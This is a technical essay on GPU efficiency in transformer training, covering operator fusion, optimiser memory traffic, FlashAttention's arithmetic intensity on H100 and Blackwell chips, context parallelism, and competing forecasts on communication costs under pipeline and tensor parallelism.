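Fusion makes the narrow layer about 24% faster and the widest one less than 3% faster. Halving the number of movements has the same effect on the ratio as doubling the width, so fusion gives small models much of the advantage that large ones get from their size. This affects comparisons between model sizes, because utilisation rises more steeply with width in unfused code than in fused code.

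Fusion saves less time than a count of memory movements suggests. Ivanov and colleagues fused the bias, dropout, residual addition and normalisation after BERT's attention block, which cut their time from 170 to 102 microseconds. Fusing the feed-forward bias, activation and dropout cut their time from 348 to 183 microseconds. The complete layer ran 1.30 times as fast as PyTorch's, but the share of time spent on operations other than matrix multiplication fell only from 39% to about 35%, partly because better data layouts had sped up the multiplications too. Fusion helps more when the original code is less efficient. Pati and colleagues found that a fused normalisation needed only a sixth to an eighth of the time and memory traffic of one built from many small operations.

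*Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) reports that fusion also raised the throughput of two much larger models, by 19% for a GPT-3 model with 175 billion weights and a width of 12,288, and by 11% for a model with 530 billion weights and a width of 20,480. The gain shrank almost exactly in proportion to 1/D. Both gains are far larger than the table would suggest, partly because the fused operations included softmax.

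Tensor parallelism is probably another, because every chip still normalises the full set of vectors and applies dropout to it, as *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* points out. The cost model in *RPEG* (2026), a system for training reasoning models, adds a fixed time per layer for such work. In the unfused example, every chip would still make 14 of the 30 movements in full. Splitting the layer of width 12,288 across eight chips would raise its ratio from 6% to about 26%, which is worse than the ratio for an undivided layer a third as wide. Sequence parallelism avoids this by dividing the tokens among the chips for these operations, and it sends no more data between chips than tensor parallelism alone.

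### Are transformers limited by data movement?

One objection to estimating training speed from matrix multiplications alone is that transformers are limited by the movement of data between HBM and the registers beside the arithmetic units, even when all the required data is already in HBM. The BERT profile supports this objection, and Ivanov and colleagues reach much the same conclusion, calling training memory-bound.

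One could argue that the bottleneck affects small operations such as normalisation and softmax, not large matrix multiplications. The small operations take a minority of the time (about 40% in BERT), so they might help hold utilisation at around 40%, but they would not push it down to 10%.

The derivation supports the reply on which operations are affected. The objection holds for a narrow, unfused layer, where the chip spends almost as long on vectors as on weights, but not for transformers in general, because the ratio of vector time to weight time falls as the layer gets wider. Ivanov and colleagues overlook this when they estimate that their method could save $3.6 million of GPT-3's $12 million training cost. That 30% saving assumes that GPT-3 would speed up as much as a BERT layer, although it is 12 times as wide. In the Megatron-LM test, fusion saved about 16% of the time at GPT-3's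 size, even with softmax included.

But the reply is also wrong to treat BERT's 40% as a constant. At a width of 12,288, the operations in the table alone would allow 94% of peak on one chip, or 97% with fusion. If a model that wide runs at 40%, and tensor parallelism hasn't multiplied those operations, most of the loss must come from other causes, such as attention, communication between chips or clock speed.

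### The optimiser step

After the backward pass, the optimiser updates every weight. Adam, the usual choice, keeps two running averages per weight. For each update, it reads the weight, the gradient and both averages, then writes back the weight and the averages, all as four-byte values. If it also writes a two-byte copy of the weight for the next forward pass, it moves 30 bytes per weight. It does only a handful of FLOPs per weight, so this step is memory-bound too.

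The optimizer update's memory traffic grows with the number of weights, and so does the arithmetic of training, at six FLOPs per weight per token. Their ratio therefore doesn't depend on the layer's width or the model's size. If N tokens pass through a chip's weights between updates, the update on an H100 takes about 1,480/N times as long as the matrix multiplications, which is 36% for 4,096 tokens and 9% for 16,000.

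Pati and colleagues measured this for LAMB, a relative of Adam designed for large batches. LAMB took 7–20% of BERT's training time, and more when each step had fewer tokens. With the number of tokens fixed, its share also rose as the layer got wider. This is consistent with the formula, because the time for normalisation and similar operations grew more slowly than the rest, so both LAMB and the multiplications took a larger share of the total. In the Llama 3 profile, the optimiser's time stayed constant across batch sizes and sequence lengths and was a marginal part of the total.

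Large runs usually spend less time on the optimiser because they use more tokens per step. In the Megatron-LM tests, the smallest model had 1.7 billion weights and a full copy on each of 32 GPUs, and each copy processed about 33,000 tokens between updates. The trillion-weight model had only six copies, each spread over 512 GPUs, and each copy processed about a million tokens. On H100s, the formula would give 4.5% for the small model and 0.14% for the large one. Sharding, which divides the update among the 32 copies, could also bring the small model down to 0.14%, because each GPU would update 1/32 of the weights.

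## Attention as the sequence gets longer

A weight multiplication depends on how many tokens are on the chip, regardless of how they are split into sequences. A chip does the same multiplication, with the same arithmetic intensity, for 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens as for one sequence of 16,384. Longer sequences raise that intensity only if they increase the number of tokens per chip, and adding the same number of tokens as short sequences would raise it just as much. The split also makes no difference to normalisation and the other memory-bound vector operations.

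Attention is the exception, because it compares tokens within a sequence. In each attention head, every token has a query, a key and a value, which are vectors of h numbers (often 128). The head takes the dot product of every query with every key, which gives a T × T matrix of scores for a sequence of T tokens. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one, and each token's output is the average of all the values, weighted by its row. Computing the scores and averaging the values are both matrix multiplications, and they take 2T²h FLOPs each, or 4T²h in total. If the total number of tokens stays fixed, doubling T halves the number of sequences and doubles the arithmetic in attention.

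Language models use a causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so they need only about half of the scores. The formulas below count all the scores unless they mention the mask.

### Arithmetic per byte in one head

The intensity of attention depends on what the program does with the T × T matrix. A simple program writes the scores to HBM, reads them back for softmax, writes the resulting weights and reads those for the second multiplication. That makes four passes over T² numbers, or 8T² bytes in bf16. The queries, keys, values and outputs add 8Th bytes, so the intensity is

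$$\frac{4T^2h}{8T^2 + 8Th} = \frac{h}{2}\cdot\frac{T}{T+h}.$$

For h = 128, this ratio cannot exceed 64 FLOPs per byte at any sequence length, because the arithmetic and the memory traffic both grow with T². At that limit, an H100 can reach at most 214 teraFLOPS, or 22% of its peak.

A better program never writes the scores to HBM. Each multiprocessor holds a block of b queries and streams in all the keys and values. For one block, this takes 4bTh FLOPs and moves 4Th bytes of keys and values, plus 4bh bytes of queries and outputs. The intensity is bT/(T + b), which is close to b for long sequences. Blocks of 128 queries give about 128 FLOPs per byte, still below the H100's ridge point of 295, and a longer sequence can't raise the intensity above 128.

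In the best case, attention reads each query, key and value from HBM once and writes each output back once. The traffic is then only 8Th bytes, and the intensity is T/2. The table gives the results for h = 128.

| T | Scores written to HBM | Blocks of 128 queries | Everything read once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 57 | 114 | 512 |
| 4,096 | 62 | 124 | 2,048 |
| 16,384 | 63 | 127 | 8,192 |

Only the last column supports the claim that longer sequences make attention easier to run near peak. The intensity in that column passes the H100's ridge point at T = 590, or at T = 1,180 with a causal mask, which halves the arithmetic but not the traffic. In many recent models, G query heads share one set of keys and values. *How To Scale Your Model* gives an intensity of TG/(G + 1) for these models, so with eight query heads per set and no mask, attention passes the ridge point at T = 332.

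GPUs can get close to the last column because the multiprocessors share the L2 cache, as they do in a weight multiplication. The keys and values of one head take 512 bytes per token, so 16,384 tokens take up only 8.4 MB of the H100's 50 MB cache, and all 132 multiprocessors can work on the same head from there. Past about 98,000 tokens, the keys and values no longer fit. But if the multiprocessors read the same keys and values at about the same time, with 128 queries each, the chip behaves like a single block of about 16,900 queries, and its intensity is far above the ridge point.

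### Studies in which intensity falls with length

Two studies of inference found that longer sequences eventually lower the intensity of the whole model. *Full Stack Optimization of Transformer Inference* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2023) calculated 160 FLOPs per byte at 128 tokens, 231 at 512 and 118 at 4,096 for BERT-Base, a model of width 768, processing one sequence with one-byte numbers. *Optimized Spatial Architecture Mapping Flow for Transformer Accelerators* (Xu, Tahmasebi and colleagues, 2024) also found a peak at 512 tokens, both for BERT-Base and for a small GPT-3 model reading its prompt. Xu and colleagues warned of a severe memory bottleneck from 4,000 tokens onward.

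The rise up to 512 tokens comes from the token count. With only one sequence, making it longer means each weight is applied to more tokens, and the intensity of the feed-forward multiplications in Kim and colleagues' table rises from 212 to 559 and then to 1,069. Processing several short sequences together would have had the same effect.

The later fall in FLOPs per byte comes from writing the attention scores to memory, which both studies assume. At 4,096 tokens, Kim and colleagues attribute 44% of the traffic to the two attention multiplications and 49% to operations outside the matrix multiplications, mostly softmax. As the sequence grows, the attention multiplications rise from 64 to 102 to 124 FLOPs per byte. With softmax counted separately, they approach a ceiling of 2h, which is 128 for one-byte numbers and a head dimension h of 64. Softmax and the other small operations do only two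 or three FLOPs per byte, so they pull the average down as their share of the traffic grows.

Removing only the score traffic from Kim and colleagues' count gives about 170, 360 and 840 FLOPs per byte at the three lengths, so the ratio no longer falls as the sequence gets longer. Xu and colleagues propose the same remedy, operator fusion, and built a tool that searches for good fusions on specialised accelerators. Their warning applies to programs that keep attention's steps separate.

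### How FlashAttention works

Softmax makes fusion harder in attention than in the layers described earlier. Each weight is an exponential divided by the sum of all the exponentials in its row, so the program seems to need a whole row of scores before it can use any of them. *How To Scale Your Model* credits Rabe and colleagues (2021) with the first way around this. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a fast GPU program.

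For one block of queries, the current form of the method runs as follows:

1. Load the queries into on-chip memory. For each query, start a running maximum m, a running sum ℓ and an output vector o.
2. Load the next block of keys and values, and compute the scores for that block on the chip.
3. Let m′ be the larger of m and the biggest new score. Multiply ℓ and o by e^(m − m′), so that the old totals use the new maximum.
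4. For each new score s, add e^(s − m′) to ℓ, and add e^(s − m′) times the matching value to o. Then replace m with m′.
5. After the last block, divide o by ℓ and write the result to HBM, together with m + log ℓ.

Subtracting the maximum keeps the exponentials from overflowing. The maximum cancels in the final division, so the method is exact apart from rounding. Suppose each block holds one token, and a query's scores are 1 in the first block and 3 in the second. After the first block, the running maximum m is 1 and the running sum ℓ is 1. The second block raises m to 3, so ℓ becomes e⁻² + 1, or 1.135, and the second token's weight is 1/1.135, or 0.88. Ordinary softmax gives the same weight, e³/(e + e³).

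The original FlashAttention held a block of keys and values while looping over the queries, so it had to write partial outputs to HBM repeatedly. FlashAttention-2 (2023) reversed the loops, so that it holds a block of queries while looping over the keys and values.

The backward pass needs the softmax weights again. Storing them would bring back the T² traffic, so FlashAttention recomputes them, block by block, from the queries, the keys and the one number it saved per query. This adds one matrix multiplication to the six that attention otherwise needs in training, which increases the arithmetic by about a sixth. Recomputation saves both memory and time here, although it usually saves memory but takes more time. On an A100, with sequences of 1,024 tokens and the attention shape of GPT-2 medium, Dao and colleagues cut HBM traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and the running time from 41.7 to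 7.3 milliseconds.

The FlashAttention paper also proves that if on-chip memory holds M numbers, FlashAttention moves on the order of T²h²/M numbers, while the simple program moves on the order of Th + T². A block of keys and values can fill on-chip memory, so FlashAttention needs about Th/M blocks. For each block it passes over all the queries, which moves about Th numbers, for a total of about T²h²/M.

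Dividing the arithmetic by this traffic gives an intensity on the order of M/h, which does not depend on T. As with plain matrix multiplication, data movement eventually grows as fast as arithmetic, and the size of on-chip memory limits the intensity. The matching lower bound is weaker than Hong and Kung's. Dao and colleagues showed that no exact method can improve on this scaling at every M between h and Th, but their proof relies on the top of that range, where the formula gives only the traffic needed to read the inputs once. A better method for some smaller M remains possible.

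### Measured speed on the H100

*FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues) tested attention alone on an H100. It isolated the effect of sequence length, T, by varying T while keeping the total at 16,384 tokens. The table gives forward-pass speeds in teraFLOPS for a head dimension of 128. The speeds with a causal mask count half as many FLOPs as those without one.

| T | Standard attention | FlashAttention-3 | FlashAttention-3, causal |
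|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 74 | 482 | 304 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 607 | 443 |
| 2,048 | 119 | 678 | 554 |
| 4,096 | 133 | 717 | 624 |
| 8,192 | 139 | 750 | 668 |
| 16,384 | out of memory | 760 | 697 |

As the sequence gets longer, standard attention levels off at 14% of peak, below the 22% ceiling for programs that write the attention scores to memory. FlashAttention-3 rises from 49% to 77%, or from 31% to 70% with a causal mask. Running at 760 teraFLOPS requires at least 227 FLOPs per byte read from HBM. A block of 128 queries cannot reach that ratio alone, so the multiprocessors must be sharing keys and values through the cache.

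HBM traffic explains little of the climb, so the climb is weak support for the claim about longer sequences. Without a mask, reading everything once would allow 858 teraFLOPS even at 512 tokens, and HBM shouldn't limit throughput at all from 1,024 tokens upwards. A more likely cause is the fixed time needed to start and finish each block of queries. The number of query blocks is the same in every row, but each block loops over more keys as T grows, so this fixed time becomes a smaller share of the total. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) describes the same effect on newer chips, where short loops also leave less independent work to overlap with softmax.

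Shah and colleagues report a top bf16 rate of 840 teraFLOPS, 85% of peak, with a head dimension of 256. The preprint of *FlashAttention-3* (2024) gave 740, or 75%. FlashAttention-2 reached only 35% on the same chip, so better software raised throughput more than any increase in sequence length beyond 512 tokens in the table.

### Exponentials on Blackwell chips

Softmax needs one exponential per score, and GPUs compute exponentials on a separate, much slower unit. In one clock cycle, an H100 multiprocessor can do 4,096 FLOPs of matrix multiplication but only 16 exponentials. Each score requires 4h FLOPs across attention's two matrix products, where h is the head dimension, so the exponentials take 64/h times as long as the multiplications. That is 100% as long when h is 64, 50% when h is 128 and 25% when h is 256.

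This ratio doesn't depend on T or D, so longer sequences and wider models don't make the exponentials a smaller share of the work, but bigger heads do. In Shah and colleagues' tests without a mask, the best rates were 57% of peak with a head dimension of 64, 77% with 128 and 85% with 256. The hardware can also compute exponentials and matrix multiplications at the same time. FlashAttention-3 alternates two groups of threads so that one computes softmax while the other multiplies matrices, which raised the speed in one test from 570 to between 620 and 640 teraFLOPS.

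Blackwell made the imbalance worse because the B200 doubles the rate of matrix multiplication per multiprocessor but leaves the exponential rate unchanged, so the ratio becomes 128/h. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,024 cycles for the multiplications in a tile of 128 queries and 128 keys, and the same number for its exponentials. Its program computes 10–25% of the exponentials on the general-purpose units with a polynomial, which is accurate enough once the result is rounded to bf16. The program also skips the rescaling in step 3 unless the maximum has risen a lot. It reaches up to 1,613 teraFLOPS, 71% of the B200's peak.

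The backward pass is limited by traffic with shared memory, the fast memory inside each multiprocessor, rather than by exponentials. Zadouri and colleagues count 3,328 cycles per tile for this traffic, against 2,560 for multiplication and 1,024 for exponentials. Pairing multiprocessors so that each loads half of one operand cuts the traffic to 2,688 cycles, still 5% more than multiplication. According to the paper's introduction, these other resources exceed multiplication by 25–60%, but its cycle counts show a tie in the forward pass and an excess of 5–30% in the backward pass.

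Stashuk and colleagues removed all hardware exponentials from the main loop. Their program approximates the exponential in bf16 with a few fast instructions and keeps the number subtracted from the scores fixed, so it never has to rescale. Without a causal mask, the forward pass ran about 13% faster than FlashAttention-4 at every length from 1,024 to 32,768 tokens and reached 1,787 teraFLOPS, about 79% of peak. In a separate profile, the matrix units were busy for about 96% of the cycles.

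This indicates that softmax is a limit on the B200, but Stashuk and colleagues didn't test the changes separately, so we don't know how much of the 13% came from the exponentials. The speedup also came with lower precision. In their accuracy checks, the largest relative error in the gradient of the queries was 1.5%, against 0.24% for FlashAttention-4. For causal attention, which language models use, they kept the hardware exponentials, and their forward pass was 1.5% slower than FlashAttention-4's.

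NVIDIA has since doubled the rate of exponentials in the B300, which brings the ratio back to 64/h. With heads of 128 and bf16 numbers, exponentials then take half as long as the multiplications and no longer set the limit. Blackwell multiplies 8-bit numbers twice as fast as bf16 and 4-bit numbers four times as fast, but the number of exponentials stays the same, so they take longer relative to the multiplications. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) identifies softmax as the bottleneck once the multiplications use 4 bits.

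*FLAMIA* (Velikonivtsev, Koltakov and Kuznedelev, 2026) also identifies exponentials as a major bottleneck in the forward pass. Its 8-bit attention was 10–40% faster than the fastest alternative on a B200 over the forward and backward passes together, well short of the doubling that the matrix units alone would allow. Part of the shortfall comes from converting the inputs to 8 bits, which is memory-bound.

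### Attention's share of the arithmetic

How much these limits matter depends on how much of a model's arithmetic is attention. The heads together have D numbers per token, so attention takes 4TD FLOPs per token in each layer's forward pass. A modern layer, with three feed-forward matrices and an inner width of 4D, has 16D² weights and needs 32D² FLOPs per token for them. The ratio is

$$\frac{4TD}{32D^2} = \frac{T}{8D}.$$

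The backward pass doubles both sides, apart from FlashAttention's recomputation, so the ratio holds for training as a whole. The older layer with 12D² weights gives T/(6D). For a width of 8,192:

| T | Attention FLOPs relative to weight FLOPs | With a causal mask |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 6% | 3% |
| 8,192 | 12.5% | 6% |
| 65,536 | 100% | 50% |
| 131,072 | 200% | 100% |
| 1,048,576 | 1,600% | 800% |

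At ordinary training lengths, attention is a small part of a large model's arithmetic, and doubling the width halves its share. Narrow models reach the crossover at much shorter lengths, such as 8,192 tokens for a width of 1,024.

Attention can take a large share of the time even when it accounts for a small share of the FLOPs. Suppose a forward pass has T and D both at 8,192, a causal mask, and weight multiplications running at 80% of an H100's peak. At the 35 teraFLOPS that standard attention reached in Shah and colleagues' causal test at this length, attention would take 1.4 times as long as all the weight multiplications and pull the combined rate down to 35% of peak. At FlashAttention-3's 668 teraFLOPS, it would take about 7% as long, and the combined rate would be 79%. Making a model wider shrinks attention's share of the work, which raised utilisation substantially with standard attention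 but adds little with FlashAttention-3 at ordinary lengths.

The ratio also affects reported MFU. The rule of six FLOPs per weight per token leaves out attention, which is half of the required arithmetic at a width of 8,192 with causal sequences of 131,072 tokens. A run with a true MFU of 40% would therefore be reported as 20% under this rule, or as 60% if the team counted the full attention square, ignoring the causal mask.

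### Spreading one sequence over several chips

Long sequences don't fit in a single chip's memory. For a model of width 8,192 with 64 layers, saving only the input of each layer takes about a megabyte per token in bf16. That is 137 gigabytes for 131,072 tokens, more than the 80 gigabytes on an H100. Long sequences also limit data parallelism, because each batch contains fewer of them. A training step of 16 million tokens contains about 2,000 sequences of 8,192 tokens but only about 128 of 131,072. If every sequence has to stay whole, data parallelism can divide that step among at most about 128 replicas of the model.

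Context parallelism divides each sequence among c chips, with T/c tokens on each. The weight multiplications need no extra exchange of tokens, and they stay compute-bound as long as each chip keeps well over 300 tokens. But in attention, every chip needs the keys and values of the whole sequence. One method, ring attention, arranges the chips in a circle. Each chip computes attention with the keys and values it holds while passing them to its neighbour and receiving the next set. The running maximum and sum from FlashAttention let each chip combine the results from these sets in any order.

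For each head, a chip does 4(T/c)Th FLOPs in the forward pass and receives nearly 4Th bytes from other chips. Its intensity over the link is about T/c FLOPs per byte, which equals the number of tokens on the chip, or half that with a causal mask. With a fixed number of chips, longer sequences make this traffic easier to hide behind computation. If the number of chips grows in proportion to T, the intensity stays the same. The weight multiplications add more work per byte exchanged, so the ratio for the whole layer depends on width as well as length.

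To keep communication from becoming the bottleneck, an H100 needs to do about 2,200 FLOPs per byte sent over NVLink and 19,800 per byte sent over the network between servers. With a causal mask, attention alone provides enough work if each chip has about 4,400 tokens inside a server or about 39,600 across servers. If 16 query heads share each set of keys and values, these requirements fall to about 275 and 2,500 tokens. The backward pass does two and a half times as much arithmetic and sends roughly twice as much data, because it also has to send gradients for the keys and values, so its ratio of compute to traffic is similar.

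The causal mask also makes the work uneven across chips. If each chip takes one continuous stretch of equal length, the chip with the last stretch has the most keys to process. With 16 chips, it does 1.94 times the average amount of attention work, and the others wait for it. To balance the work, the sequence can be cut into 32 equal pieces, with one chip taking the first and last pieces, another taking the second and second-last, and so on.

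Meta used this pairing in 2024 for the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion weights. It divided sequences of 131,072 tokens among 16 chips, so each held 8,192 tokens. The chips gathered all the keys and values before computing attention instead of passing them around a ring, which made irregular masks easier to handle. Sixteen query heads share each set of keys and values in this model, so the intensity is about 65,000 FLOPs per byte. Even over the network between servers, gathering would take about 30% as long as the attention arithmetic at peak speed.

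Irregular masks are common because training sequences often consist of several documents packed together, with attention confined to each document. For attention, T is then the length of a document. A sequence of 131,072 tokens made of 32 equal documents needs 1/32 of the attention arithmetic of a single document of the same total length. Real documents vary in length, which unbalances the work again. Velikonivtsev and colleagues designed their scheduler to even it out within a GPU.

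Meta also limited long sequences, which take more compute per token, to a small part of the run. It trained the model mostly on sequences of 8,192 tokens, then lengthened them in six stages that used about 800 billion of the more than 15 trillion training tokens.

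## Splitting one model across many chips: two studies with opposite forecasts

To stay busy, an H100 must do about 2,200 FLOPs per byte moved over the links between chips inside a server and about 19,800 per byte moved between servers, far more than it needs per byte of HBM traffic. Whether a larger model reaches these figures more easily depends on what crosses the links, which depends on how engineers divide the model.

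In 2023, two groups studied splitting a model across chips, both starting by counting the FLOPs and bytes in a transformer layer. Ryabinin and colleagues concluded that larger models can need less network capacity per unit of computing. In *Tale of Two Cs*, Pati, Aga and colleagues forecast that communication would take up to half of training time as models grew, and up to three quarters if chips kept improving faster than networks.

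### What a pipeline sends

A pipeline passes only activations and their gradients between its stages. For each token, the forward pass through a layer with 12D² weights takes 24D² FLOPs for the weights and 4TD for attention. The last layer on a chip then hands on D numbers, or 2D bytes in bf16. A chip with k layers therefore does

$$\frac{k(24D^2 + 4TD)}{2D} = k(12D + 2T)$$

Under the square-cube law for transformers, compute per token grows with D(D + T) and traffic with D, where D is the model width and T is the sequence length. FLOPs per byte sent therefore grow with D + T. The backward pass does twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass and sends back a gradient the same size as the data sent forward, so it does twice as many FLOPs per byte.

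The number of tokens cancels out, so it doesn't cap the ratio as it does for HBM traffic. The weights stay on their chip, and the ratio grows with width without limit.

Inside a data centre, though, most models passed the threshold long ago. With sequences of 2,048 tokens, a layer as wide as GPT-3's (12,288) does about 150,000 FLOPs for each byte it sends on, more than seven times what an H100 needs to stay busy over the links between servers. A width of about 1,300 would meet that threshold. The law matters mainly on much slower links, the kind Ryabinin and colleagues had in mind.

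### The test at 500 megabits per second

They placed 12 transformer layers on 12 servers, each with one V100, and passed one 512-token sequence at a time through them. The servers were connected at 500 megabits per second, 1/800 of the network bandwidth of an H100. In some runs they also added latency, a fixed delay on every exchange. The table gives the share of time the GPUs were busy.

| Layers tested | Width | No added latency | 100 ms | 200 ms |
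|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 768 | 18.0% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| "xxlarge" | 4,096 | 32.1% | 14.9% | 10.1% |
| GPT-3 size | 12,288 | 82.1% | 60.2% | 48.5% |
| Three layers per chip, 8-bit activations | 4,096 | 89.5% | 71.5% | 59.2% |

Utilisation rises with width, as the law predicts, and would rise in proportion if the link were the only limit. Tripling the width from 4,096 to 12,288 came close, raising utilisation 2.6 times. But going from 768 to 4,096, a factor of 5.3, raised it only 1.8 times. Small matrices run inefficiently, so the narrow model probably kept its GPU busy for longer per FLOP, which looks like higher utilisation here.

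The last row shows a way to get the benefit without increasing width. It has the same width as "xxlarge", but each chip holds three layers and sends half as many bytes per number, so the ratio is six times as high. This raised utilisation more than tripling the width did.

Latency hurts large models less for a different reason. The delay is the same for any message, so it matters less when each stage has more work to do. A delay of 100 milliseconds, roughly that between continents, cut utilisation to 73% of its earlier level for the GPT-3-sized layers and to 15% for BERT-base. Software overhead on a single chip also matters less when there is more work to do.

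Ryabinin and colleagues warn that these percentages measure only the share of time the GPU was running the model, however efficiently. So 80% means 80% of the speed the same software would reach on an infinitely fast network, not 80% of peak FLOPS.

For each sequence, a GPU in the middle of the GPT-3-sized pipeline must receive roughly 12.6 megabytes of activations and as many again of gradients, assuming 16-bit numbers. That takes about 0.4 seconds at 500 megabits per second. Its layer needs 5.5 × 10¹² FLOPs per sequence, so the GPU can't have averaged more than about 14 teraFLOPS, an eighth of the V100's peak. A GPU that did its arithmetic at 40% of peak would have finished in 0.12 seconds and been busy only about 30% of the time. The experiment supports the trend the law predicts, but it doesn't show that a wide model can train near peak FLOPS over a home internet connection.

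A larger test by the same group shows that faster chips lose a larger share of their throughput to the network. The group ran a 48-layer model of width 4,096 on cheap cloud machines, in three stages of 16 layers, with 8-bit activations. The 16 layers of each stage shared one set of weights. On 400 T4s, a low-power GPU, the pipeline reached 92% of the throughput it would have had with a perfect network. On 56 A100s it reached 66%, because faster chips finish computing sooner and then wait for the same link.

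Without weight sharing, the figures fell to 46% and 32%. This is probably because several machines served each stage and had to average their gradients, and 16 separate layers have 16 times as many gradients as one shared layer.

### Where the law fails

Ryabinin and colleagues make an exception for sharded data parallelism, in which each chip stores a fraction of every weight matrix and fetches the rest just before using it. Fetching a D × F matrix moves 2DF bytes, and multiplying it by B tokens takes 2BDF FLOPs. Traffic and compute both grow with the weights, so the chip does B FLOPs per byte at any width. They calculate that at 100 megabits per second, a model with a billion weights would spend 5.5 minutes communicating for each forward and backward pass.

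Tensor parallelism follows the law in principle, because the chips exchange activations. But the chips exchange them inside every layer. Ryabinin and colleagues estimate that at 500 megabits per second, tensor parallelism would be practical only for layers more than 65,536 units wide, and they recommend pipelines instead.

### Slicing every matrix

Pati and colleagues, the AMD group that had profiled BERT, studied tensor parallelism combined with data parallelism. If t chips share a layer, each holds 1/t of every matrix and computes only part of each sum. The chips then add up their partial results and each receives the total, an operation called an all-reduce. Each training step requires four all-reduces per layer, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, and the next multiplication can't start until the all-reduce before it finishes.

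More slices mean less arithmetic per chip, but the result they have to add up stays the same size, D numbers per token. Leaving out constants, the ratio of compute to this serial traffic is

$$\frac{D(D+T)/t}{D} = \frac{D+T}{t}.$$

Data parallelism adds a second kind of traffic because copies of the model must exchange gradients. Each chip holds on the order of D²/t weights, sends that many gradients, and does D²/t FLOPs per token. The ratio of FLOPs to gradients sent is therefore the number of tokens per device, regardless of width. A chip can send one layer's gradients while it computes the next layer's, so this traffic slows training only when it takes longer than the arithmetic.

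Pati and colleagues expected both ratios to fall because models were outgrowing memory. The number of weights rises with the square of the width. The largest models had grown from 8.3 to 540 billion weights while the memory on a GPU had only quadrupled, from 16 to 64 gigabytes. Training teams would therefore have to cut each layer into more slices, which lowers the first ratio, and put fewer sequences on each chip, which lowers the second.

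They estimated the number of slices by starting from a Megatron model with 3.9 billion weights and a tensor-parallel degree of eight. They multiplied that degree by the growth in model size and divided by the growth in memory. A model with 540 billion weights is 138 times as large, so with four times the memory it would need about 277 slices. Their own range for the largest models was about 250–550.

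The researchers had four MI210 GPUs, far too few to train such models, so they timed each operation in BERT on one GPU and projected the times for larger models. They assumed that matrix multiplication time grows in proportion to the number of tokens and the square of the width. The projections differed from measured times for individual operations by about 15% for matrix multiplications and 11% for all-reduces. BERT's matrices are too small to run at full efficiency, so the method overstates how long large multiplications take, and the true share of communication would be somewhat higher than projected.

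For the configurations they thought realistic, serial communication took 20–50% of running time. The top of that range came from a model 65,536 wide, with some ten trillion weights, cut into 256 slices. They projected that if FLOPS kept growing two to four times as fast as link bandwidth, as they judged it had between 2018 and 2020, the share would rise to 30–65% at a factor of two and 40–75% at a factor of four.

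Gradient traffic was less of a problem on the hardware available to the study. With 4,096 tokens per device, it took 20–55% as long as the computation that could overlap with it, but with chips four times as fast relative to the links, it took 80–210% as long in the cases tested. All of these timings used the fast links inside one server, but gradients often have to travel between servers.

### One formula with different things held fixed

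When t = 1, (D + T)/t equals D + T, the ratio for a pipeline. Ryabinin and colleagues kept every matrix whole as the model widened and placed the layers on separate chips. Pati and colleagues let the number of slices, t, grow with the model. In the cases they thought realistic, t rose in proportion to the width, D, so D/t stayed constant and the ratio fell as T/t shrank.

Their projections also show the square-cube law. At a fixed tensor-parallel degree, the share of time spent on communication falls as the model gets wider. The table applies the formula to three of their widths with 4,096-token sequences.

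| Width | Slices in the forecast | (D + T)/t | The same with 16 slices throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 16 | 512 | 512 |
| 16,384 | 64 | 320 | 1,280 |
| 65,536 | 256 | 272 | 4,352 |

The two studies therefore disagree about memory. A single layer of GPT-3's width has 1.8 billion weights, which take about 29 gigabytes with their gradients and Adam's running averages, at a typical 16 bytes per weight. Ryabinin and colleagues left the optimiser out of their timing test, and their system can keep the optimiser's data in the servers' ordinary memory. Pati and colleagues counted all 16 bytes against the GPU's memory. They mentioned that pipelines could limit the number of slices, but left pipelines out of their analysis because they leave chips idle at the start and end of each step.

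### How training teams divided later models

Two of the models behind the forecast had already been trained with far fewer than hundreds of slices. Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion weights, used a tensor-parallel degree of 8, and Google's PaLM, with 540 billion, used 12. The makers of the leading closed models rarely publish their layouts, but the technical reports for several large open models describe the layouts used. Meta used a degree of 8 for the largest Llama 3 model in 2024. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 without tensor parallelism that year, and Moonshot AI did the same with the trillion-weight Kimi K2 in 2025.

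| Model | Weights | Tensor-parallel degree | Pipeline stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 8 | 35 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 12 | none |
| Llama 3 | 405 billion | 8 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 1 | 16 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 1 | 16 |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models, which replace much of the tensor-parallel traffic with traffic between experts.

Pati and colleagues came close to predicting how many chips would have to share one copy of a model. For GPUs with 80 gigabytes, their rule gives 217 for Megatron-Turing NLG and 166 for Llama 3. The actual numbers, found by multiplying the last two columns, were 280 and 128. But they wrongly assumed that every chip would hold a slice of every matrix. Most of the division was between layers, where the square-cube law applies.

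The ratio (D + T)/t rose eightfold between the 3.9-billion-weight model that Pati and colleagues started from and Llama 3, although they expected it to fall. It was 384 for the earlier model, with a width of 2,560 and sequences of 512 tokens, and is 3,072 for Llama 3, with a width of 16,384 and sequences of 8,192 tokens.

In a pipeline with p stages and m batches per step, each chip is idle for p − 1 out of every m + p − 1 turns. With 16 stages, each chip is idle 48% of the time with 16 batches and 19% with 64. Engineers can also reduce idle time by giving each chip several separate groups of layers, as Meta did, so that work reaches the last chip sooner. With eight groups per chip, 16 batches would leave each chip idle about 10% of the time. More groups mean more transfers between chips, but in wide layers the transfers take little time compared with the computation. More batches require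 more sequences per step. The critical batch size limits that number, and so limits how many chips one run can use.

With sharding, copies of a model don't each need to store the optimiser's data. At 16 bytes per weight, Llama 3 would fill 81 H100s before storing any activations, but its weights alone, in bf16, fit on 11. If the copies divide the remaining data among themselves, a larger model no longer needs proportionally more slices. PaLM's training took this furthest, spreading the weights over 256 groups of chips with no pipeline.

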